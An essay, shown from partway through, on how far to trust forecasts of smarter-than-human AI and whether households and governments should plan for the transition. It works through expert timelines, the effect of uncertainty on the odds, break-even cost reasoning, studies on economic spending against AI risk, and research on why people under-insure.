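The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years away, just inside that range, which is a reason to be a little wary of it. The dates in the two earlier surveys were 45 and 38 years away, well outside the range.

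### Two arguments for ignoring the forecasts

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson gives reasons for working on other things that don't depend on forecasters being biased. The most important comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first, and to avoid guessing how long the original problem will take. People did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, he writes, but before then even the greatest mathematicians couldn't say anything very useful about how far off a proof was.

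Aaronson went further than this argument allows. He had worked on AI himself, including a team of football-playing robots at Cornell, and if forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away. In a comment below the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, accused him of mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a century away and when it was five years away.

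The Riemann hypothesis has since become an example for Yudkowsky's side. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used it to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, and added that its age hinted that a proof probably wasn't close. That was sensible then, but someone who made the same argument in 2025 would have been wrong by November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof.

Aaronson also argues that since some clever people already worry about the Singularity, the rest have less need to. This division of labour works quite well for research. A few specialists can watch for asteroids on everyone's behalf, and perhaps a few can study superintelligence. But they can't decide how much a bus driver in Leeds should put into her pension, or pass a law without the votes of people who aren't specialists.

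In his 2007 talk, Vinge argued that long-term thinking would be impractical in a future with a Singularity, because what follows one is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". This argument would hold even if the date of the Singularity were certain. For example, if people can't tell whether wages or private property will exist in 2060, they can't judge whether this month's pension payment is too large or too small.

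But Vinge's next point was that the Singularity might not happen, in which case planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he devoted the whole talk to futures without it, including one in which elderly nerds in care homes are asking in 2040 where it is. For those futures he recommended cheap spaceflight and settlements that could survive without the Earth. In effect, he was advising people to plan for the futures in which planning can help. A worker who follows that advice keeps paying into her pension, as she would if she had never heard of Vinge.

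His argument also applies only to the years after the transition, not to the ten years before it, when people will still have employers and landlords. And Aaronson doubts that the aftermath would be so hard to understand. Any computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps more slowly. If minds work in a similar way, people might be able to follow what superintelligences do in extreme slow motion.

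### What doubt does to the odds

Neither argument shows that the transition won't come soon. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic has to infer that the early dates can be ignored because the forecast is unreliable, and this inference is often a basic arithmetic mistake.

Suppose the best guess for the arrival date is 2050, and the uncertainty around it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how wide the curve is, with about two-thirds of the probability lying within one standard deviation of the middle. If the standard deviation is 5 years, 2035 is three standard deviations before the middle, and the chance of arrival before then is about 0.1%. If it is 15 years, 2035 is only one standard deviation before the middle, and the chance is 16%. If it is 25 years, the chance is 27%.

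Only someone who trusts the forecast that smarter-than-human machines will arrive in 2050 can ignore the possibility of 2035. Doubting the experts spreads the probability over a wider range of dates, which makes early dates more likely as well as late ones.

The bell curve does exaggerate this. With a standard deviation of 25 years, it gives an 18% chance that the transition happened before 2027, but it didn't happen. The last column below excludes the years that have already passed and rescales the remaining probabilities. The table also includes a case of extreme doubt.

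| Standard deviation | Chance of arrival before 2035 | Same chance, given no arrival before 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 15 years | 16% | 10% |
| 25 years | 27% | 12% |
| 100 years | 44% | 5% |

After this correction, more doubt raises the chance of an early arrival only up to a point. Someone who is extremely unsure spreads the probability over several centuries, which leaves less for the next eight years. Even so, they give arrival in those eight years a 5% chance, about forty times the confident forecaster's figure.

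Forecasters' probability curves are rarely symmetrical. The ones Ord collects rise steeply over the next few years and then fall slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, and he gives about a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. His median is 2038, and he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive within 3 years and a 90% chance that it will arrive within 100.

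Greater uncertainty about the date also makes late arrival more likely. In the original example, the chance that the transition has still not come by 2065 rises from 0.1% to 16% to 27% as the standard deviation increases. A worker who stopped saving for a retirement in 2065 because the experts said 2050 would be ignoring the chance of late arrival, which is the opposite of the sceptic's mistake.

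Ord illustrates another mistake with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also consider it plausible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor assumes it won't and carries on as usual. Ord also argues that waiting for experts to agree about AI may not help, because they probably won't agree until it is already changing the world, and by then there will only be time for hurried responses.

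### Too little evidence for any curve?

A sceptic can reject the bell curve altogether, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to base it on. The 2050 in the example is a guess, the standard deviation is a guess at how far off that date could be, and the resulting 27% looks like knowledge only because it is a number. Much in the surveys supports this view, since rewording a question can double the predicted wait. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a commentary on a forecasting tournament, suggests that the long-range answers read more like opinion polls than predictions. Tetlock and colleagues, citing a later book by Kay and Mervyn King, describe a related worry that such exercises falsely reassure people that the unknowable is knowable.

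Giving a range instead of a single date doesn't necessarily make a forecast reliable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* combines forecasts from a 2022 tournament with a model of how much computing advanced AI would need. The result for the superforecasters is 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Even this 85-year range is only as good as the model, and the true date could easily lie outside it if the model is wrong.

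This objection is a good reason not to rely on the figures, and nobody should cash in a pension because of the 27%. But it doesn't justify ignoring the early dates, because living as if nothing will happen before 2035 amounts to using a figure close to zero. If the evidence is too poor to support 27%, it is also too poor to support 0.1%, the figure for the person in the example who trusted the experts most.

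The sceptic's best answer is that people ignore many possibilities without estimating how likely they are. They take out mortgages, for example, without working out the odds of an alien landing. On this view, nobody needs to assign a probability to a strange claim until there is some reason to take it seriously. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, calls this a very reasonable first reaction, and had it himself. He then asks how much evidence the claim would need, given how likely one should think it is before looking at any details of AI.

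One way to estimate the chance of AGI is to consider only how long people have been trying to build it without success. The simplest method is one that eighteenth-century mathematicians applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After *N* years of failure, the chance that the next *m* years will also fail is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, *N* is 70. For the eight years up to 2035, this gives 71/79, or about a 90% chance of failure and a 10% chance of success. The formula tends to give high estimates of success because it assumes even odds in the first year. A more conservative 2021 analysis, summarised by Karnofsky, gave 8% by 2036 (with a range from 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

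The weakness of this method is that it can be applied to almost any ambition. If serious work on human hibernation began in 1967, the formula would also give that a respectable chance of success by 2035. The method can't show that AGI is coming, but it does show that a few decades of failure are poor evidence of failure in the next one. The claim that AGI is coming therefore needs less support from other evidence than its strangeness suggests, and a good deal of such evidence has appeared lately, which isn't true of hibernation.

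*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is sceptical of the AI researchers' numbers, because writing papers on one kind of algorithm doesn't make anyone good at judging the whole field. But it compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts think will explode and 70% think won't. A passenger would be foolish to take the experts' disagreement as a reason to board. The article is right that disagreement among experts isn't reassurance, though the comparison is slightly unfair, because engineers have seen aeroplanes explode and know why, and a passenger can take another flight.

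### Is it still a fifty-year question?

When Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity was almost four decades away. It is now 19 years away, which is shorter than many mortgages, and plenty of people expect something similar sooner.

Ord quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the meaning of "long" timelines has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next thirty years, if it came this century at all. Now many of them say 10 or 20 years. Ord's examples of people with long timelines include Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a much shorter timeline. He said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in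 2026 or 2027. Even the expert panel's conditional median of 2050, discussed in the previous section, is only 24 years away.

Some forecasts still look more than fifty years ahead. The researchers' date for the automation of every occupation is 2116, ninety years away, so a forty-year-old need not plan for it herself. But machines that do most mental work are now expected sooner, so the relevant record is that of forecasts made 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters have made large mistakes over these periods but have still done better than chance, at least on slow-moving subjects. People also regularly rely on forecasts of this length. A pension projection for 2050 depends on assumptions about wages, share prices and life expectancy, and few savers disregard it just because experts failed to foresee the crash of 2008.

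A nearer date isn't necessarily a better forecast, as the optimists of the 1960s also gave near dates and were wrong. But everyone can check a near date fairly soon. Kokotajlo's median has already moved from 2027 to 2030, and about thirteen months remain of Amodei's two years. Ord worries that if 2027 passes quietly, people will treat the whole idea as discredited. A quiet 2027 would fairly count against anyone who had confidently named that year, but someone whose median is 2038 already expects 2027 to pass without a transition.

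## Is it pointless to plan for an unlikely upheaval?

Low odds alone don't make planning pointless. Someone who gives smarter-than-human machines a one-in-ten chance of arriving before 2035 may see no point in planning for them, since nine times out of ten the effort would be wasted. Yet hardly anyone calls seat belts pointless, though people fasten them on thousands of journeys that end safely, because they take two seconds to fasten and help a great deal in a crash. Plans for smarter-than-human machines usually take longer, and it is much less clear how far they would help.

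### When a plan is worth making

Call the probability of the event *p*, the improvement that the plan brings if the event comes *B*, and the cost of the plan *c*, with *B* and *c* in the same units. The planner pays *c* whatever happens. If the event comes, she ends up better off by *B* − *c*, and if it doesn't, she is worse off by *c*. Weighting each result by its probability gives the plan's expected value:

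*p*(*B* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *pB* − *c*

The plan is therefore worth making when *p* × *B* exceeds *c*. The break-even probability is *c*/*B*.

| Cost (*c*) | Improvement if the event comes (*B*) | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | None: not worth making even if the event is certain |

At one-in-ten odds, only the plan with a *B* of 50 is worth making. The plan with a *B* of 5 would be worth making at higher odds, but the third plan wouldn't be worth making even if the upheaval were certain, because it costs 2 and gains 1. So even when an upheaval's low probability doesn't rule out planning, a plan may help too little to be worth making.

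*B* measures how much difference the plan makes, which may have little to do with the size of the event. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, but stocking tinned food would do almost nothing to protect a household from a hostile superintelligence, so the *B* of that plan is about zero. Someone who says "it's too unlikely to bother with" may mean "there's nothing I could do", which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

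Some plans are useful even if the event never comes. If a course costs 2 but is worth 1 to the student whatever machines do, its net cost is 1. With a *B* of 5, the break-even probability then drops from 40% to 20%.

### How low can a reasonable probability be?

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's forecast into three steps, each of which requires the one before, and asks what range of probabilities a reasonable person could give each step. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of *p*, the probability of the Singularity.

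| Step | Sceptic | Moderate range | Enthusiast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers reach human intelligence within 100 years | 10% | 20–80% | 90% |
| If so, they rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves | 10% | 20–80% | 90% |
| If so, the world changes beyond recognition | 20% | 30–80% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | about 1–50% | just over 70% |

Nielsen argues that even a sceptic should give the first step at least a 10% chance. A sceptic who said 1% would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and he thinks nobody has one. Enthusiasts can't justify 99% either, because there may be obstacles that nobody has noticed, or civilisation may suffer a major setback. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

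One commenter on the essay objected that the answer depends on how many steps one chooses. Someone who splits the first step into several and gives each a sceptical 10% ends up with a product close to zero. Nielsen replied that the probabilities of the smaller steps must still multiply to a sensible figure for the whole. Suppose a sceptic adds four further conditions after intelligent machines are invented, such as their owners letting them run freely, and gives each one 50%. The chance that all four hold is then one in sixteen, so the sceptic would have to be more than 93% sure that people would keep such machines locked up after inventing them, which has almost never happened with an important technology.

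His arithmetic is right, but the commenter still has a point. The 0.2% comes from three sceptical guesses, and a sceptic who started with six steps at 10% each would have reached one in a million and felt just as reasonable. The method therefore can't establish a minimum probability. It is more useful for getting sceptics to say which step they think will fail, and why.

Another commenter worried that the same reasoning would give respectable odds to any "tea-cups in the sky". Nielsen answered by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit around Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, their designers controlled the weight tightly, and a hidden teapot would have been noticed when the craft manoeuvred. People can give the teapot tiny odds because they know a lot about how it would have to get there, but nobody knows enough about what prevents a machine from thinking to do the same for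 thinking machines.

The sceptic's chain of steps may also be too strict for the transition as a whole. As a third commenter pointed out, software with ordinary human intelligence could transform the economy without improving itself, because its owners could copy it in minutes and run it faster than a brain. The first step also looks more likely than it did in 2011. The expert panel, using a narrower definition, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. That figure would raise the sceptic's overall probability to 1.6%, even if the other two steps stayed at their lowest values.

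### Does a 1% chance justify 1% of GDP?

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity warrants spending 1% of GDP on preparing for it. The two percentages do not have to match, because whether the spending breaks even also depends on how much it would improve the outcome. A country that spends 1% of GDP every year for ten years spends a tenth of one year's GDP in total. If the chance of a singularity is 1%, that spending breaks even only if it would make the outcome of a singularity better by the equivalent of ten years' GDP.

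That is less demanding than it sounds if the event is a catastrophe that would kill everyone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, nearly 120 times annual GDP per person. To break even, the spending would need roughly a one-in-twelve chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Tegmark's slogan omits that figure, although most of the argument depends on it.

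In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models a country choosing between consuming its income and spending some of it to lower a one-off risk of extinction. His main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending one entire year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people already alive.

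Jones also works out when a country should spend nothing. In the main case, people would pay about 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. Multiplying that by the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (one half) and by the ten years available gives 3, and spending is worthwhile whenever this number is above 1. If the spending were a fifth as effective, the number would fall to 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing, even though the risk would still be 1%. Spending nothing is also best if the risk is 0.1%.

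Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1%, as Tegmark recommends, in about 65% of the simulations, and zero in 33.1%. These shares depend on Jones's assumptions, so they aren't the odds that Tegmark is right. Jones assumed that every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99% was equally likely, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety research changes the chance of extinction.

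The objection that the same argument would justify spending on any imaginable disaster works well against the slogan, but less well against the formula. A hundred people, each predicting a different catastrophe with a 1% probability, could together claim all of GDP. But an invented disaster doesn't start with a probability of 1%. Somebody has to give reasons for that figure, and for AI, the survey of researchers, machines' recent results and the efforts of large companies provide some. *B* is also zero if the person predicting the disaster can't describe a response that might work.

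The objection is strong again when *B* has no limit. If the loss includes every person who might ever live, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it can justify almost any cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that such arguments go too far, since they would have governments impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They propose that governments instead use what present citizens would pay for their own safety. This limits *B*, so planning for far-fetched disasters fails the test.

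### Too many upheavals to prepare for

Nobody has time to prepare for every serious danger, so a plan whose expected benefit outweighs the effort can still be a bad use of time if something else would do more good.

Economists have found a similar problem for whole societies. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters that are certain to come, each of which would halve consumption. Preventing either one would be worth giving up 40% of consumption and would cost only 35%, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But once a society has given up 35% to prevent one disaster, further sacrifice hurts more, and preventing the other is worth only about 33%. The society should therefore prevent only one. It also shouldn't always start with the worst disaster. In another of their examples, with three disasters, a society does best by preventing the two lesser ones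 and not the worst one.

This supports people who prepare for only some disasters, but not people who prepare for none. In the two-disaster example, preventing neither is the worst of the three choices. If the first disaster were the only danger, preventing it would be worth only 33% of consumption. The second disaster makes preventing the first more valuable, because losses hurt more when other losses may be coming too.

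A household can also prepare for many upheavals at once. Suppose a plan requires a sacrifice of 2 and brings an improvement of 12 if an upheaval comes, so it is worth making only if the chance of that is above about 17%. A single upheaval with a 4% chance doesn't justify the plan. But if the same plan helps in any of five unrelated upheavals, each with a 4% chance, the probability that at least one comes is about 18%, and the plan is just worth making. Good health, neighbours who would help and skills that more than one employer wants are all useful in many upheavals. A household can treat the transition as one of several reasons to have them, and needs no separate plan for it.

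### The value of waiting

Waiting requires nothing today, and people will know more next year. Suppose the transition has a 20% chance of arriving. Acting now on the plan with a cost of 2 and a *B* of 5 then loses 1 on average. But suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that a clear sign will appear within a year. If it appears, the probability of the transition rises to 80%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to zero. Someone who waits and acts only if she sees the sign gains 2 on average when she acts. At the start of the year, waiting is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is better than acting now or never acting.

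Waiting would have been better even if the transition had been likely, as long as the delay did no harm. But if a late start halves *B* to 2.5, someone who has seen the sign gives up 2 for an expected gain of 2, so waiting is worth nothing. A person can rewrite a will in a week, but training as a nurse takes several years, and legislatures often need longer to pass and enforce a law. Waiting for proof therefore only works for preparations that people can still finish after the proof arrives.

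Jones's model isn't about learning, but it gives some idea of how a short warning limits preparation. With twenty years before the danger arrives, the best policy is to spend 10.2% of GDP a year, which eliminates about three-quarters of the removable risk. With five years, the best policy is to spend 16.9% a year, which eliminates less than half.

The value of waiting can also be a reason to delay the machines. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that a society may do better to adopt a transformative technology later if its harm is irreversible. Someone who thinks too little is known yet to prepare for superintelligence might also think too little is known yet to build it.

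Waiting also has to include looking, since someone who never thinks about the transition again will miss the sign.

### One person among millions

The usual complaint about collective plans is that one person's effort would make no difference at any date, in which case waiting wouldn't help either. Shulman and Thornley's figures help show how serious this complaint is. They describe a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using cautious official values, they put the benefit to Americans at $646 billion or more.

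Split among 330 million people, the cost is about $1,200 each, and the benefit is worth about $1,960 each. But if one American pays $1,200 alone, and the benefit rises in proportion to the money, her own share of the extra safety is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Each person is therefore better off leaving the payment to others, even though everyone would gain if everyone paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it would remain even if every citizen agreed about the danger.

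(The 0.1 points are a judgement, and the programme would fail the test if the true figure were below about 0.06. Most of the money would also go on biological threats, with no more than about $10 billion for AI.)

Countries and companies face the same difficulty. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion programme with the same effect would not be worth the cost to the United States alone, but would be worthwhile for a coalition that shared it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company races because it reasons that the others will race anyway and that it may be safer than they are.

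The free-rider argument assumes that people count only the benefit to themselves. If someone cares as much about other Americans as about herself, the $1,200 she spends alone still buys about $1,960 of safety, because the tiny improvement reaches 330 million people. Most people care about strangers less than that, but they still care somewhat, and a vote or a letter costs far less than $1,200. Taxes also avoid the problem, since a citizen who votes for the programme pays only if everybody else does. Private plans don't have the problem at all, because whoever pays for retraining keeps the new skill.

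### Do people act only when a response seems to work?

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how frightening health messages affect behaviour, looks much like the break-even formula. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes its two parts. In the threat appraisal, people ask how bad the danger is, how likely it is to reach them, and what they enjoy about carrying on as they are. In the coping appraisal, they ask whether the recommended action works, whether they could do it, and what they would have to spend or give up. A smoker who fears cancer but doubts that he can quit may deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying the risk.

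This theory predicts that people act only when they see both a threat and a response that works. If so, the same increase in fear should affect people more if they trust the response, just as a higher *p* matters more when *B* is large.

The evidence that coping beliefs matter is stronger than the evidence for this combined effect. Balla and Hagger summarise two meta-analyses from 2000, which found that beliefs about the threat had only small correlations with intentions and behaviour, while coping beliefs tended to have larger ones. *Meta-analysis on application of Protection Motivation Theory in preventive behaviors against COVID-19* also found that people's confidence that they could carry out the protective action mattered most, though the theory's overall effect was modest. But few researchers have tested whether threat and coping beliefs reinforce each other, and their results conflict.

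*From believing in climate change to adapting to climate change*, a Dutch study of flooding and heat by van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg, followed people for a year, which makes it more useful than a single questionnaire. It found that people who saw greater risks had stronger intentions to protect themselves, but were no more likely to have acted by the end of the year. People who thought the measures worked and that they could carry them out were more likely to have acted. These beliefs didn't strengthen the link between worrying about the climate and acting, although the theory predicts they would.

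Not every study finds that beliefs about efficacy matter. Silver, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Threat Appraisal, Efficacy Appraisal, and Behavior Change*, surveyed 582 residents of Atlantic Canada about two weeks after a severe storm. These beliefs had no effect on what people had done, while anxiety and looking for information did. Perhaps efficacy matters less when a storm is hours away and the precautions are familiar. Cause and effect can also run backwards in a correlation, because someone who has already put up flood boards will feel that she can protect her house. Experiments avoid this problem, and some have changed people's use of sunscreen and condoms, but they usually tried to change several beliefs at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

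The transition lacks most of what makes flood boards appealing. No official leaflet lists what to buy, and no survivors of an earlier transition can recommend what worked. If coping beliefs matter as much as most of these studies suggest, another alarming forecast will probably make people more worried without making them do much. Their doubts that preparing would help may come from timidity, or they may have judged correctly that *B* is small. A psychologist can't tell which by measuring efficacy beliefs, because that depends on whether a useful response exists.

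### Planning without a forecast

The argument so far needs a value for *p*, and many people don't trust any of the available estimates. Analysts who advise on water supply and flood defences often have the same problem. They use the term deep uncertainty for cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably in most of them, rather than choosing the best option for the most likely future. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a version called robust decision-making, which can run a plan through thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions in which it fails.

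A household can do a crude version on paper. Take an office worker with three options and three possible futures, and score each combination out of 10. (The scores here are invented.)

| Option | Machines stay much as they are | Office jobs disappear | Nobody needs a job | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as before | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Leave work to retrain | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
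| Keep the job and take an evening course | 9 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in that future. If office jobs disappear, the worker who carried on gets 2 when she could have had 8, so her regret is 6. The evening course never leaves her more than 2 points short of the best score, even though it isn't the best option in any of the three futures.

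She reached this answer without stating a probability, but probability still matters. On these scores, the course does better on average than carrying on only if office jobs have more than a 20% chance of disappearing. If she is confident that the chance is 5%, she should carry on. Her answer also depends on which futures she considers. Adding one in which evening courses turn out to be disastrous would change it, however far-fetched that future was, so she still has to decide which possibilities to include.

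Flood planners also arrange decisions in sequence. The long-term plan for the Thames estuary starts with maintaining the existing defences and delays larger works until measurements such as sea level show they are needed, while still leaving enough time to build them. The office worker could similarly take the course now and decide in advance what would make her leave to retrain, such as two rounds of redundancies in her department. She would need to choose an early enough sign, since retraining might take three years and her redundancy pay might last six months.

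A simple plan takes an evening of thought and perhaps an hour a year to check for signs that the upheaval is coming, so it doesn't need to do much good to be worthwhile. Like any private plan, though, it won't help if a superintelligence kills everyone.

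## Is it like going uninsured, or not planning for a windfall?

Having no plan for smarter-than-human machines is like going uninsured if they bring ruin, and like not planning for a windfall if they bring riches. Many people who go uninsured are not being sensible, so the comparison with them does not by itself justify having no plan.

### Who goes without cover

About 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance, according to a federal estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods. But most houses are unlikely to flood, so the 4% overstates how careless homeowners are.

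*Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairer figure. It combines estimates of flood damage for 92 million houses with records of federal policies. About 6 million of the houses faced some expected damage, and a third of those had a policy. The paper then picks out 2.2 million houses for which a year's premium would be no more than the expected annual damage. Anyone who dislikes risk should insure such a house in full, because the payouts would, on average, at least cover the premiums. Only 40% of these houses had any policy, and 88% had less than full cover.

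The 88% includes people who had little choice. Nearly a quarter of the underinsured households had already bought the federal programme's maximum cover of $250,000, and others couldn't afford the premium. But most of the underinsured had no flood insurance at all.

Earthquake cover is also uncommon. The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* shows that 15% of the state's homeowners' policies came with it in 2025. The cover cost an average of $1,440 a year, on top of about $2,340 for the ordinary policy.

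The figures for illness and death are harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026) reports that 37% of private-industry workers could join an employer's long-term disability plan in March 2026. Some of the others buy their own policies, and many could claim Social Security, so fewer than 63% have no protection. In a survey by the insurance industry's research group, LIMRA (2026), 52% of Americans owned life insurance and 38% needed some or needed more, though the industry has an interest in a high estimate of need.

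Wills are the oddest case, because everyone dies and yet many people never make one. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults, 32% of whom had made a will. A childless 25-year-old who rents a flat loses little by waiting. But only 46% of people in their sixties had a will, and the figure didn't pass half until people reached their seventies. Low probability can't explain this delay, so it may not be the main reason people don't prepare for less certain events either.

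The effort of planning seems to matter a good deal. Where employers offer life insurance, 98% of workers take it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Life insurance benefits* (2026). Employers usually pay most of the cost, so this doesn't show that workers would buy the same policy themselves, but it does suggest that few people object to being insured. Employers don't offer plans for superintelligence, so people would have to make their own.

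### Do people treat a small chance as no chance?

The best-known explanation for the missing flood insurance comes from the economist Howard Kunreuther. In the 1970s his team interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake areas, as Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues describe in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). The team chose a flood group in which half were insured, so they could compare people who had bought insurance with people who hadn't, but couldn't measure how rare insurance was. Kunreuther came to think that people stop thinking about a disaster when its chance is below a certain threshold of concern, so they don't weigh the loss against the premium.

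Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by asking people to imagine six urns, each holding 1,000 balls. A player who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had bought insurance for one point. One urn held a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250, each with a loss of 4 points. The average loss was one point for every urn, so the insurance was always fairly priced. People mostly insured against the likely small losses and not the unlikely large ones, although insurance is meant for the latter.

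The psychologists offered two explanations. One was Kunreuther's threshold. The other was that each additional point lost hurts slightly less than the last, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. Someone who feels this way would rather take a small chance of the large loss than accept a small loss for certain.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the result. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but used money instead of points and described the chances as losses per thousand rather than with coloured balls. The premium again equalled the average loss.

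| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 game (points) | Loss in Vienna (money) | Vienna students who preferred insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 42% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28% |

The students preferred to insure against the large, unlikely losses. Theil concluded that the 1977 preference resulted from the experiment's design. He also describes a study that kept the urns but used money. It found no clear preference when it presented the questions together. *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, 2008) also found that people bought more insurance as the loss became less likely, with the average loss held constant. The researchers argued that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than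 the low probability must be responsible.

People may go without flood insurance for several reasons, some of them sensible. Liao and Mulder (2024) show in *What's at Stake?* that owners with little equity in their homes have a weaker incentive to buy it, because much of the risk falls on the lender. Owners may also expect public help. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when only about 17% of the worst-affected residents had flood insurance, the federal government paid more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance. In focus groups reported by NAIC (2026), the association of US insurance regulators, people mentioned cost, lack of time, distrust of insurers and the government, and a belief that the risk was low.

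Other reasons look more like mistakes. *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied people with federal insurance whose heavily subsidised premiums went up. About a quarter cancelled, although the cover still cost less than a fair price, and the cancellations closely followed bad press about the reform.

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that people ignore possible disasters because the odds are small. Homeowners do go uninsured, but this has too many causes to show how the same people would treat a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence.

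### Too much weight, or none

Small probabilities can also frighten people more than they should. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for both errors. In it, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability, and they give small probabilities too much weight. With the formula and typical values they published in 1992, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%, and a one-in-a-million chance counts as about seventy in a million.

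But people also simplify a choice before they weigh it, and they may round a very small chance down to zero. Near zero, according to *Rediscovering Risk*, "all bets are off". A homeowner with a 0.1% chance of a flood might pay several times the fair premium, or she might refuse a very cheap policy, depending on whether she has rounded the risk away. The theory can therefore describe someone who buys a lottery ticket but doesn't insure his house. It is less good at predicting whether he will overweight a small chance or ignore it.

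How people learn the odds seems to make some difference. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites research in which people tended to give a small probability too much weight when they read it and too little when they learned it from experience. Experience misleads people about rare events because they usually haven't seen one. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, someone who has lived beside it for twenty years has an 82% chance of never having seen a flood.

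Nobody has lived through a transition to smarter-than-human machines, though people have read forecasts of one. Someone who dwells on a forecast of catastrophe may well worry about it too much, while someone who relies on experience will see no reason to worry until the event happens.

People do learn from their neighbours' floods, at least for a while. Kunreuther and Robert Meyer described a cycle in which people ignore a disaster before it happens, pay close attention afterwards, and then forget it. If the transition to smarter-than-human machines happens only once, people who follow this cycle will pay attention too late to prepare for it.

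### One year or thirty

A danger that looks too small to bother with this year can be large over a working life. If it has a chance *p* of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 55% |

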